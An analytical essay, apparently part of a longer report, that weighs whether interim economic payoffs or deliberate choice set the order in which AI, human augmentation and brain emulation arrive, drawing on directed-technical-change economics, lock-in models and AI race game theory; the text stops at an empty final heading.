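# What steers the path of AI and human augmentation: payoffs during development or deliberate choice

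## The claim, its versions and what would count as evidence

Intelligence beyond the present human level could come about in several ways. Engineers could build it in machines. Doctors and geneticists could raise the abilities of human brains, or a computer could run a simulation of one. People could also use better tools to think better with the brains they have. These routes differ in cost, in danger and in who would hold power at the end, so a great deal may depend on which comes first and in what form. According to one long-standing claim, research follows the routes that bring rewards during development, and this determines the order of arrival, leaving little room for a deliberate decision by humanity as a whole.

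### The routes

In artificial intelligence (AI), the thinking happens in a machine that people have designed or trained. Customers pay for AI long before it matches a person at every kind of task, even for a program that can only translate or only write code. Much of the value of such programs comes from automation, in which a machine does a task in place of a person.

Biological augmentation changes the human mind itself, by means that include drugs, genetic changes, embryo selection (choosing among embryos by their predicted traits) and brain-computer interfaces (devices that read signals from the brain, write signals to it, or both). Its aims vary widely, from raising an average person to an IQ of 140 to taking a Nobel laureate beyond the human range. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) that caffeine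 may make some people smarter but will not make anyone substantially smarter than Einstein.

Whole brain emulation is a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to think as that brain does. An unfinished emulation does not think, so any reward before it is finished has to come from by-products such as better scanners and better knowledge of neural circuits. Those by-products may lead to something other than an emulation. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, warns that people who try to build emulations may instead get "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows from the brain's design without copying any one brain.

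Tool augmentation gives a person software or machines for a task the person still directs, without changing the brain. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, guessed that a Ph.D. with a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any existing written intelligence test.

Vinge used the term "intelligence amplification" for both tool augmentation and biological augmentation. Some of the projects he suggested were ordinary computer science, such as mixed teams of humans and programs at chess tournaments, shared databases for committees, and the internet. Others involved surgery, such as nerve-to-silicon connections for artificial limbs, a direct brain link of perhaps 100 bits per second for stroke patients, and electrode grids in place while an animal embryo's brain develops. The two kinds should be distinguished, mostly because different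 people pay for them. Tools share chips, engineers and customers with AI, and the same program can assist one worker and replace another. A brain implant has to get through animal experiments, surgery, clinical trials and a medical regulator before it has a market, so a boom in AI assistants is not evidence that smarter humans are coming.

### Three arguments for the claim

Vinge argued that competition would drive the development of superhuman intelligence. He listed four routes to it: computers that "wake up", networks that do so together with their users, very close human-computer interfaces, and biology. All but the biological route depended on computer hardware, and because hardware was steadily improving, he expected superhuman intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030. He thought that governments could not prevent this even if all of them feared it, because advances in automation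 bring such an economic, military or "even artistic" advantage that banning them only "assures that someone else will get them first". He also thought competition would favor more dangerous designs, since rules strict enough to keep a machine mind safe would make it less able than an unrestrained one.

Vinge still thought people could influence the route by setting the initial conditions. He compared this to starting an avalanche, and admitted that the right nudge may be hard to find. He thought intelligence amplification was very likely a much easier route than pure AI, because humans come with the hardest development problems already solved. Part of his case for it rested on what this report calls interim payoffs: the money, military advantage or useful knowledge that a line of research yields before it reaches its final goal. Artificial limbs and portable computers both have a market,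 and work on either brings person and machine closer together. He had hoped that this route would also be clearly safer, but in the end it did not look that way to him, because augmenting individuals "creates a rather sinister elite".

Yudkowsky argued from prerequisites. We do not have "total freedom to pick a path that sounds nice and reassuring", he wrote, because some technologies are likely to precede others. To show this he took a deliberately extreme plan: scan people into computers neuron by neuron, upgrade them slowly until they are super-smart, and let them face the problem of machine intelligence. He worked backward from what the plan requires:

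- A faithful simulation has to reproduce every accident of biology that affects thinking, so it needs far more computing power than the brain itself contains.
- Scanning in such detail most probably requires molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things atom by atom), which would also make computers vastly more powerful.
- For some years before the scans are good enough to run, researchers would have extremely detailed pictures of neural circuits at work, and would be trying to understand them.
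- Upgrading the simulated mind without driving it insane takes a detailed understanding of how the brain produces intelligence.

By the time anyone could finish the plan, they would therefore have had, for some time, much more computing power and probably much better cognitive science than it takes to build an AI. Yudkowsky compared the plan to getting a Boeing 747 by enlarging a bird. But he said he had no strong confidence that AI is easier or safer than every way of enhancing a human.

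Almost all of this chain would hold even if nobody could profit from either technology. The exception is the step about brain pictures, which resembles an interim payoff because knowledge that researchers gather on the way to one goal serves another goal first. The payoff theory and the prerequisite theory both predict that AI comes first, so seeing that happen would be little help in deciding which is right. The informative cases are those where engineering allows either order but financial incentives favor one.

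Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the boldest and most recent statement of the claim in *The future of AI is already written*. They hold that people will end up with "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", and by much the same means, whatever anyone chooses now. They belong to Mechanize, a company that wants to hasten the full automation of work, and their essay ends with a job advertisement. This is a reason to check the argument, but it does not refute it. They use both mechanisms, arguing that a tree of prerequisites that nobody designed limits what a society can develop next, and that economic incentives make sure somebody develops it. They cite cases of simultaneous invention as support. They also apply the argument to the form AI will take, and expect agents that replace workers to outcompete tools that assist them.

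Barnett and colleagues also concede that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, though not forgo it, and that the rule applies only to technologies that offer "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". They use this second limit to explain why the world has so far done without human cloning. These concessions make the thesis much narrower than its slogan, and the one about delay is hard to reconcile with the part about order.

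### Destination and order

Even if a technology will eventually be built, what people do can still matter. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) gives a careful version of the idea that things will eventually be built, called the technological completion conjecture. It holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". The conjecture can be true even if people never develop some particular machine, because different technologies can provide the same capability, as balloons and airplanes both provide flight. Bostrom takes the conjecture seriously because a neglected route to a capability rarely stays neglected. General progress in instruments and understanding keeps making the route easier, until a tiny effort is enough.

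The conjecture could still be false. Some physically possible capability might be too hard to develop, however long people try. Or people might continue doing research forever but never develop a technology that they could have developed and that was the only way to an important capability. This would amount to permanent technological restraint.

Even if the conjecture is true, it concerns only where technological development ends up. Bostrom allows that funding one line of research over another can bring some capabilities sooner, that if history were re-run the Industrial Revolution might happen elsewhere or not at all, and that people may obtain a capability and never use it. In the same paper he compares prediction to following a traveler when we may have no idea where she will be after an hour but be quite certain that she will have arrived after five.

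Differential technological development is the strategy of speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, so that the protective ones come first. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces the term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, answers the objection that steering is futile if every feasible technology eventually gets built. Even then, a vaccine that exists before the engineered virus is worth more than one that comes ten years later, and where protection cannot come first, a shorter gap leaves less time for disaster. Timing also affects what sort of society receives a technology, so if civilization is slowly getting better at handling dangerous ones, there is a case for delaying the worst. Bostrom acknowledges that gaining time does little against a danger if protection remains much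 harder to build than the weapon, even at technological maturity.

Some arithmetic shows how delay and order are connected. Let technology A be due in year *a* and technology B in the later year *b*. Suppose that people delay A by *d* years and bring B forward by *s* years. Then B arrives first exactly when

*d* + *s* > *b* − *a*.

Delaying the earlier technology by three years and speeding up the later one by three years reverses their order if the natural gap is five years, but not if it is fifty. So Barnett and colleagues cannot both grant that people can delay particular technologies and hold that the order is fixed, unless they add that the gaps are long, the delays are short, or delays affect all technologies equally. Delays do spread when technologies share an ingredient, as slower progress in computer chips would hold back both AI and brain emulation. Yudkowsky's position fits this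 arithmetic better. He recommended thinking about the "pragmatically available latitude" to speed technologies up or slow them down, which is *d* + *s*, and doubted that it is large enough to reverse the order if one technology is naturally much easier than the other.

### Three parts and three strengths

The claim about payoffs and choice has three parts, and they can come apart:

1. Interim payoffs predict the order in which technologies arrive.
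2. Deliberate global choice, meaning a decision by all or nearly all the states that could develop a technology to build it, delay it or forgo it, rarely changes that order.
3. So the deciders are the funders, the competitors and the buyers.

The third part does not follow from the other two. Legislatures, courts, regulators, boards of directors and professional bodies all operate between the level of the individual customer and that of humanity as a whole, and any of them might move a technology forward or back without a global decision. It may also be that nobody decides. Yudkowsky expected augmentation to be slow partly because he feared that regulatory agencies would not approve experiments on humans. If he was right, medical regulators push augmentation back relative to AI without ever having chosen between the two.

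Some payoffs exist because a government created them, through a defense contract, a subsidy, a patent or a liability rule. Interim payoffs might then predict the order of development perfectly, even though the government had made the choice. Nielsen reformulates the problem as how to align the institutions of a liberal society, "including, crucially, the market", with differential technological development. Someone who succeeded at that would be steering through payoffs. It is therefore sensible to ask, in each case, who set the payoff and what they wanted from it.

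How much of the claim a person should believe depends on how strongly it is put.

| Version | What it holds | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | The order and the form are nearly fixed. Decisions, whoever makes them, cause only delays too small to change the order. | A well-documented case in which a decision let another technology overtake one with quick and large payoffs, or gave such a technology a lastingly different form. |
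| Moderate | Payoffs are the main influence on order and form. Laws, firms and professions sometimes shift them, and global choice rarely does. | Payoffs estimated in advance that predict the order poorly, or a series of global agreements that reordered technologies with high payoffs. |
| Weak | Payoffs attract some research, alongside curiosity, politics and accident. | Researchers who keep to their direction when prices, market size or funding change. |

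Barnett and colleagues are close to the strong version, at least in their headline sentence. Vinge is nearer the moderate one, because he holds that people are free to set initial conditions. The moderate version is the one worth debating. Few people would dispute the weak version, and it settles little because it is compatible with nearly any amount of steering.

A single counterexample would refute the strong version, so it is tempting to explain counterexamples away. Barnett and colleagues may well be right that cloning would take many decades or even centuries to give anyone a meaningful competitive advantage. But if defenders of the claim conclude, after people give up a technology, that its payoff must have been small or slow, no case can ever count against them. Payoffs should therefore be judged by estimates from before the decision, such as what investors were paying, generals were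 requesting or forecasters expected.

Steering means changing which technology people develop, in what order or in what form, relative to what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. A ban is no evidence of control if no one was going to build the technology anyway, and a technology that arrived despite a ban might have arrived twenty years sooner without it. Comparing countries with different laws, or similar fields of research where only one was restricted, partly solves this problem.

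### How many people have to agree

Yudkowsky sorted strategies for reducing risk by how many people have to cooperate. A local strategy needs one group with enough talent, will and money. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of some large body, such as a country's voters or the world's governments. A unanimous strategy needs everyone, because a single defector can ruin it. In his scheme, speeding up a desirable technology is local, while slowing down a dangerous one is majoritarian and difficult. Halting a technology altogether tends to require unanimity, which he called impossible. He thought raising a hundred million dollars was hard, but vastly easier than pushing through a global political change.

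How many people must agree depends partly on the technology. A majority can contain a danger when each defector does limited damage. Yudkowsky argued that if one defector could cause a global catastrophe, it makes no difference how many others hold back, and that no vote can change this "any more than the speed of light". Much of the disagreement over whether humanity can choose its path is therefore about how much a lone developer could do, and with how few resources.

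National laws, firms' decisions and professional norms do not fit fully into this scheme. A national law needs a majority in one country and binds everyone there. Internationally, it is one country's decision, and its effect elsewhere depends on whether that country has something others need, such as the largest market or the best factories. A firm that holds a product back, or builds a tool to assist people when it could have built one to replace them, acts locally, and the effect lasts until a competitor fills the gap. Professional norms can cross borders without a treaty. They work through hospitals, journals and colleagues' opinions, so they are strongest where the work needs many cooperating specialists and weakest where a small team with its own money can do the work alone.

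The asymmetry between speeding up and slowing down gives small groups more influence than the phrase "deliberate global choice" suggests. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives the example of the Mohists, a school of thought in China's Warring States era who developed and spread knowledge of defensive warfare and aided cities under attack. They aimed to make aggression impractical, and they didn't need a treaty to begin. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* also appeals to individual researchers, funders, entrepreneurs, regulators and legislators. Bostrom thinks it sensible, for instance, to discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, but he considers a general halt to technology unrealistic and, if it could succeed, catastrophic in itself.

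### Delay, reordering, redesign and prevention

People who say that humanity can or cannot "stop" a technology may mean any of four outcomes. Delay means that the technology arrives later. Reordering means that something that would have come after it arrives first. Redesign means that it takes a different form. Prevention means that it never arrives.

Some proposals with absolute-sounding names aim only at delay. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that states halt dangerous advances in AI until development can proceed without catastrophic risk, while keeping today's safe applications available. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds, and present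 the choice as one between rushing and taking the time to do it properly. Yudkowsky had already called for international agreements, including a total halt, in a 2023 op-ed in *TIME*. In the terms of his 2008 chapter, he was asking for something close to unanimity, which shows how bad he thinks the alternatives are.

Delaying AI can change which technology arrives first if other research continues during the delay. People who want enhanced humans to come before superintelligent machines hope for this, and the idea appears in the title of The Trajectory's podcast interview with Yudkowsky, *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). In 2008, Yudkowsky had refused to rely on augmentation coming first. He wrote that a plan to leave the problem of safe AI to augmented humans fails catastrophically if augmentation takes longer than AI. He feared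 that it would, because biology is slow to work with and even geniuses take years to learn their art. In the arithmetic above, the available delay looked too short to close the gap. A halt of several decades would change that calculation, though two years probably would not be enough.

In *Keep The Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues against building systems that are autonomous, general and highly capable all at once. He would instead develop "Tool AI", which people can control and which does not replace them. He would permit an auction bot that acts on its own but can do nothing else, as well as AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go extremely well. Systems that combine two of the properties would need major efforts to manage. Barnett and colleagues deny that such a limit can last, because they expect AI that fully replaces workers to be worth much more than AI that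 assists them. However, their argument concerns the long run. They agree that AI will mostly augment human workers in the short run, so widespread use of AI assistants in offices today would fit either view.

Prevention is the hardest of the four to observe, because a technology that humanity appears to have renounced could still be developed later. The completion conjecture sets no deadline, so no finite record can refute it. History can show whether delays have lasted long enough for something else to overtake the delayed technology, and whether a redesign survived once rivals were free to abandon it.

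No single kind of evidence can test all three parts of the claim. If patents follow prices, then payoffs influence the direction of research, but a study of patents cannot show that a government would have failed to redirect it. Two inventors developing the same device in the same year shows that each of them was replaceable, but not that their society, with its markets and patent law, was too. Engineering analysis can distinguish technologies that had to come first from those that were merely profitable first. If surveys show that the public wants technologies in one order and they arrive in another, that supports the claim only where the public had some means of getting what it wanted, such as a vote, a boycott or a regulator willing to listen.

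## Economic and game models of what directs technology

Economists have a formal theory, called directed technical change, of how payoffs guide research. In it, inventors compare the profits from improving different kinds of technology. The theory supports the idea that research follows money, but one of its best-known results is that a temporary policy can permanently change the direction of research.

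### Prices, market size and head starts

The economist Daron Acemoglu set out the standard model in *Directed Technical Change* (2002). Suppose that an economy has skilled and unskilled workers, who use different machines, and that an inventor can design a machine for either group. The relative profit from the two kinds of invention is

*V*₁ / *V*₂ = (*p*₁ / *p*₂)^(1/β) × (*Z*₁ / *Z*₂).

Here 1 stands for skilled workers and 2 for unskilled ones. *V* is the value of a new design, *p* is the price of what the workers make, *Z* is the number of workers, and β (between 0 and 1) is labor's share in production. The ratio of prices gives the price effect. Goods made by scarce workers are expensive, so a machine that yields more of them earns more. The ratio of worker numbers gives the market-size effect, since a machine that more people can use sells more copies.

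An influx of skilled workers enlarges the market for the machines they use but also lowers the price of the goods they make. Which effect is larger depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily employers can replace one kind of worker with the other. For a given state of technology, the profit from inventing for skilled workers, relative to inventing for unskilled ones, is proportional to (*Z*₁ / *Z*₂)^((σ−1)/σ), where *Z*₁ / *Z*₂ is the ratio of skilled to unskilled workers. If that ratio quadruples, the relative profit doubles when σ is 2 and falls to a quarter of its previous level when σ is ½.

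Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, applied the theory to energy and added the effect of a head start. Their economy uses a "clean" and a "dirty" input. In each period every scientist chooses one of the two sectors, and a success improves a machine by a fixed percentage and earns a patent for one period. With 1 for clean and 2 for dirty, the ratio of expected profits is

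Π₁ / Π₂ = (η₁ / η₂) × (*p*₁ / *p*₂)^(1/(1−α)) × (*L*₁ / *L*₂) × (*A*₁ / *A*₂),

where η is a scientist's chance of success, *L* is employment in the sector, α is the share of machines in production and *A* is the average quality of existing machines. Prices and market size do the same work as before. The last term matters because inventors build on earlier inventions, so improving a good machine by 10% is worth more than improving a poor one by 10%.

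When the two inputs are substitutes, market size and the head start together outweigh the price effect. Scientists who are free to choose then work only on dirty machines, the gap widens, and pollution eventually destroys the environment. A subsidy for clean research can redirect scientists to clean machines. Once those machines are good enough, scientists prefer to work on them even without the subsidy, so the government can end it.

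In one example, α is 1/3, the elasticity of substitution between the inputs is 3, scientists in both sectors are equally likely to succeed, research raises quality by 10% per period, and clean machines start half as good as dirty ones. By the formulas of Acemoglu and colleagues, the subsidy then has to start at about 160% of the profit from clean research and last eight periods, by which time clean machines are slightly better than dirty ones. If the government waits eight periods before acting, the subsidy has to start at about 620% of that profit and last sixteen periods. During the transition, an economy that acts at once needs three periods to achieve the growth it would otherwise have had in one, while an economy that waits needs six.

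A temporary subsidy prevents disaster only if the elasticity of substitution between clean and dirty inputs is at least 1/(1−α), which is 1.5 in this example, and the environment starts in good enough condition. With an elasticity between 1 and 1.5, research still switches permanently to clean technology, but the use of dirty inputs keeps growing, and only permanent regulation can stop it. If the inputs are complements, so that each is of little use without the other, only ending long-run growth averts the disaster. The model also assumes that scientists can change fields freely, although real scientists have years of training in their own. Making such moves harder in the model slows the switch and changes the best policy.

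In an earlier version of the paper, Acemoglu and colleagues divided the world into two countries, North and South, and found that regulation in the North alone may be enough to avoid a global disaster if clean and dirty inputs are close enough substitutes. The best policy would still involve global coordination. But a large enough group of countries could make the clean technology good enough that other countries would want it, even without any international agreement.

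If AI and human augmentation take the place of "dirty" and "clean" technologies in the model, its prediction depends on how easily machines and enhanced humans can replace each other. If they can do so easily, AI's head start attracts still more research to AI. If smarter people and better machines make each other more valuable, the price effect draws some research back to the neglected route. It is hard to see how anyone could estimate this elasticity of substitution before there are enhanced humans to compete with machines. The sectors may also be less separate than coal and solar power, because better chips help both AI and brain emulation. Acemoglu and colleagues found that their results survive limited spillovers of this sort.

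### The date of the payoff

A patent in the 2012 model lasts one period, so scientists in the model have no reason to care about profits after that. Real investors do care about later profits but discount them. The present value of a sum *X* that arrives in *t* years is *X* / (1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the yearly return the investor could get elsewhere.

For example, two routes might each cost 10 now. The distant route pays 100 after 25 years and nothing before. The staged route produces something to sell at each stage, so it pays 8 every five years, or 40 in total over the 25 years.

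| Route | Total payments | Present value at 10% | Present value at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant | 100 | 9.2 | 29.5 |
| Staged | 40 | 11.9 | 20.4 |

A private investor who requires a 10% return takes the staged route and refuses the distant one, because at that rate the distant route is worth less than it costs. A patient state that requires only 5% would accept both, and would choose the distant route if it could afford only one. The distant route is worth its cost at any rate below about 9.65%, so fairly small differences in patience can decide whether a field of research gets any money.

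Brain emulation, which offers only by-products until it is finished, is close to the distant route, and AI is a staged one.

Firms can prefer early payoffs even when the calculation above would not lead them to. *Disruption Costs, Learning by Doing, and Technology* (2015) models a firm that has limited time to profit from a new technology, perhaps because a patent will expire or rivals may imitate it, and suffers some disruption when it switches. In the cases of interest, the firm prefers whichever of two technologies pays earlier, though both have the same social value after discounting. This bias can be strong enough that the firm chooses the technology with the smaller social value, while a government with the same discount rate would choose the other.

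Even a patient funder may have reason to refuse the distant route if the staged route might reach the same goal first and make the distant route's 100 worthless. A state with a 5% discount rate should refuse the distant route if it puts the chance of this above about two-thirds. Interim payoffs would then have decided the matter. States are also not always patient, since ministers face elections, while a rich donor may be happy to wait 25 years. One patient funder with 10 to spend is enough to keep the distant route going, so funding it is a "local" strategy in Yudkowsky's sense.

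### Small events and lock-in

Buyers also affect a technology's future. Many technologies improve as more people use them, because makers learn from experience and users benefit from one another. Arthur (1989) studied the consequences in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, using a model from his 1983 paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*.

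In Arthur's model, buyers arrive one at a time and choose technology A or B for good. Half prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Suppose that a buyer gets 10 from the technology she prefers and 8 from the other, plus 0.1 for every earlier buyer of the one she chooses. While the two technologies are nearly level, buyers follow their preferences, and A's lead moves up or down by one at random with each purchase. Once A is more than 20 buyers ahead, its extra popularity is worth more than the 2 a buyer loses by choosing the technology she likes less, so even people who prefer B choose A, and so does every later buyer. One technology or the other is certain to gain such a lead eventually.

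An observer who knew everyone's preferences and both technologies' costs still could not predict the winner, because the outcome depends on who happens to arrive early. Payoffs still shift the odds. If the people who prefer A valued it at 12 instead of 10, they would keep choosing it until B led by more than 40, and A would win about two times in three.

By the same arithmetic, the effect of a policy depends heavily on its timing. When the technologies are level, a subsidy of slightly more than 2 is enough to make every buyer choose B. When A leads by 100, even people who prefer B get 8 more from A, so the subsidy must exceed 8 to bring them back. Arthur concluded that a government with a clear favorite should tilt the process at the outset. His model is a mathematical form of Vinge's avalanche, and it implies that waiting makes the path harder to change.

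Every buyer in this model takes the best option on offer, so payoffs guide each decision, but they do not determine which technology prevails, and no one chooses the outcome. A better technology, one that would have improved faster with use, can lose because too few people tried it. With diminishing returns, where popularity makes a technology less attractive (as when the good dam sites run out), A and B share the market in a predictable way and the effects of small events average out.

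It is uncertain how far this carries over to AI. In Arthur's model, nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut prices to build an early lead, but AI companies do. Buyers in the model cannot wait, and in the simple version they ignore what others will do later. Arthur found in 1989 that expectations about later buyers can make lock-in worse. By contrast, *Technology adoption in an OLG model with forward-looking agents* (2011) finds that neither technology comes to dominate in the long run when overlapping generations of users consider both the present and the expected number of other users. Arthur also allowed that two technologies can share a market if the gains from use eventually run out. Whether lock-in to an inferior technology has often happened is a historical question, and historians dispute the famous cases.

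### A race between two developers

The analysis so far has left out competition between developers. In the next model, two developers each choose once, at the same time, whether to pause or continue. The table gives the payoff to the developer who chooses the row.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 |
| Continue | 4 | 2 |

If the rival pauses, continuing earns 4 and pausing earns 3. If the rival continues, continuing earns 2 and pausing earns 0. Continuing is therefore the dominant strategy in this prisoner's dilemma, meaning that it is better whatever the rival does. Both sides continue and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by pausing.

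Suppose that anyone who continues is sure to incur a penalty of *P*. A developer whose rival pauses then gets 4 − *P* by continuing, so mutual pausing is stable once *P* exceeds 1. If the rival continues, the developer gets 2 − *P* by continuing, so once *P* exceeds 2, pausing is better whatever the rival does.

When the penalty *P* is between 1 and 2, the outcome depends on trust, because mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable. A developer who thinks the rival will pause with probability *x* does better to pause if *x* is greater than 2 − *P*. That probability must be more than 50% if the penalty is 1.5, but only more than 10% if it is 1.9. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, and developers care only about their average payoff, the penalty has to be twice as large to have the same effect.

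If continuing also brings in revenue *v* before the race ends, both penalty thresholds rise by *v*. With revenue of 1, a penalty has to exceed 2 to make a mutual pause stable and 3 to make pausing dominant. *v* depends partly on the pause's design. If an agreement lets developers keep selling existing products, as Scher and colleagues propose, those who comply lose less revenue, so the penalty can be smaller.

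*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models agreements between states, ranking the payoffs in the same order as the table and letting each government pause or secretly advance. Cooperation gains each side 3 − 2 = 1 in the table, so an inspection system that costs each side more than 1 leaves both worse off than the race. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats an agreement as more stable when defecting first adds less to a state's chance of winning. If the other side notices a violation soon enough to keep the violator's payoff below 3, mutual pausing is stable without any penalty.

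The danger of the technology, which people often argue is penalty enough, differs from a penalty because a catastrophe hurts everyone, not only the developer who continues. Suppose that both developers expect a loss of *k* if one continues and *m* if both do. Mutual pausing is stable if *k* exceeds 1, as with a penalty. But a developer whose rival continues gets −*k* by pausing and 2 − *m* by continuing, so she pauses only if *m* − *k* exceeds 2. If the rival alone can ruin the world, *m* may be barely larger than *k*, and she has no reason to stop. Fear of catastrophe can therefore sustain a mutual pause without giving either developer a reason to pause alone.

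*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion with a richer model. Two states choose between pausing and racing, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The result depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain success is, and how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be compared with the benefit of winning safely (the penalty). Both states pause if they think the catastrophe would be bad enough and race if they fear it too little, with the temptation to race greatest when they are level. Penalties between 1 and 2 fall in an intermediate region that the paper calls "Trust". In another region, the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up.

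Aguirre and a co-author work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, and this is a reason to look closely at the paper's assumptions. The important one is that a state "pauses" by choosing maximum safety, which slows it down, though a leader with a big enough advantage can pause and still win. This is closer to careful development than to giving something up, so a state loses less by pausing than it would under a real moratorium. Roussel and colleagues also mention a model by Abraham and colleagues that includes interim returns on investment, which their own model leaves out.

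Their work extends the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

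When nobody knows anyone's capability, the solution takes a few steps. Suppose that a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the team would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway (*n* is the number of teams), and in those cases it now bears extra risk, at a cost of ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for μ = 1:

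| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In the top left case, each team has an expected payoff of ¼, whereas each would have ½ if both took full precautions. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, except that recklessness is a matter of degree. Less enmity helps a great deal, but more information does harm, because a team has more reason to gamble if it knows that it is behind or that a rival is close. This is a slight problem for verification schemes if they reveal each side's progress. An enforced agreement changes the game, though, and Armstrong and colleagues suggested agreements that move teams away from the equilibrium. They also suggested steering research toward technical approaches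 where skipping precautions brings little advantage, which in the model means raising μ.

### Competition among societies

Armstrong and colleagues took the competitors as given, but over centuries competition also affects which societies survive. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, now at Google DeepMind, built a theory on this in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Scholars mostly use "technological determinism" as a criticism, and he wanted to defend what is right in it. His theory, military–economic adaptationism, holds that military and economic competition confines societies to certain paths. People in each society can choose their technology, but societies that forgo a source of power tend to lose wars and markets, and end up conquered or copying the winners.

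Whether determinism holds therefore depends on the scale of time and place. If refusing a technology shrinks a society's relative size by one percent each year, the society will be about 10% smaller after a decade than it would have been, and 63% smaller after a century. A historian who studies one country over ten years will correctly find politics, culture and accident at work, while one who studies the whole world over three hundred years will find that nearly everyone adopted the technology. Dafoe argued that constructivists, who emphasize how people shape technology, and determinists can each be right at their own scale.

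Milner and Solstad similarly argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that competition among states makes leaders more willing to adopt new technology, because they want to avoid attack or coercion. Dafoe returned to the subject in *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 article with MacInnes and Garfinkel on how competitive pressure and technology affect the internal structure of states.

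The theory explains how payoffs could steer technology even if nobody is greedy or understands what is happening. It also explains why interim payoffs might matter more than final ones, because a state that spends everything on a weapon due in fifty years may not last that long. But competition acts on societies after a technology exists, so the theory is better at explaining why people everywhere use a technology than why it came before another. It explains little about technologies that add nothing to wealth or power. It also requires rivals, and a world government, or an agreement that nobody could profitably break, would remove the pressure. Selection that takes a century also can't help predict the order of two technologies that may arrive within twenty years of each other, unless the first brings such a large advantage that selection happens quickly.

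### The argument that markets choose badly

The path with the best payoffs is not necessarily a good one. Brynjolfsson (2022) argued in *The Turing Trap* that markets too strongly favor AI that imitates people over AI that helps them do new things. By "augmentation" he means only tool augmentation.

His main reason is economic. Under certain conditions, markets leave no way to make one person better off without making someone else worse off. Those conditions don't hold when inventions change what the economy can produce or when costs fall on outsiders. When a worker loses her livelihood, for example, her family and town are also harmed. Suppose that automating a job earns a firm 10 and costs other people 4, while a tool for the same worker earns the firm 8 and benefits others by 3. The firm automates, and society gains 6 instead of 11. A tax of slightly more than 2 on the automation would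 make the tool more profitable for the firm.

Brynjolfsson also thinks that researchers and managers tend to favor imitating humans. A professor who needs a project for a graduate student knows that copying a human ability is possible, since humans have it. Managers can easily swap a machine into an existing task and measure the saving, and labor is almost every company's biggest cost. Redesigning the whole business is harder, though it may be worth far more. His example is Amazon, which could have put robot cashiers into bookstores but instead changed how people find and buy books.

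Knowledge in a worker's head also gives her bargaining power, because nobody can take it from her. If a machine holds the same knowledge, its owner has that power instead. The trap in the paper's title is that people who lose this power and depend on the owner's generosity are in a poor position to change the arrangement later.

The weakest step in Brynjolfsson's argument is probably his claim that automation ultimately creates less value than augmentation. He imagines ancient Greeks who automate all their work and end up with plenty of clay pots but no modern medicine, and notes that 60% of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. But the Greeks' machines could do only what Greeks already did, whereas a machine that could do any human work could also do new work, including inventing. He also reported that machine learning could not do all the tasks of any of 950 occupations,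 but that finding predates today's AI agents. Barnett and colleagues disagree with Brynjolfsson about which kind of AI is worth more but agree with him about what firms will do, so a boom in automation would not show who is right about value.

In *Steering Technological Progress*, the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue that if a government could compensate losers at no cost, it should let inventors pursue whatever raises output most and then share the proceeds. They consider steering worthwhile because real taxes and benefits are costly and incomplete. They would favor inventions that work alongside labor, raise demand for poorly paid workers, or make goods that take a lot of labor to produce. As technology makes labor less valuable, the benefit of steering grows at first, then shrinks because little labor income is left to protect. At that stage, the government should rely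 more on redistribution. Their case for steering toward tools may therefore no longer hold if AI becomes good enough.

Rivalry between states may also push AI development in a bad direction. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, and assumes that work on alignment (making AI do what people intend) slows capability growth. Each country then cuts alignment to the lowest workable level, below what would be best for the world. The model formalizes a common worry, but its security formula has no term for accidents, so being careful can only reduce a country's security. The result largely restates the assumption that governments care about relative power and not about disaster.

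### Whether planners could choose better

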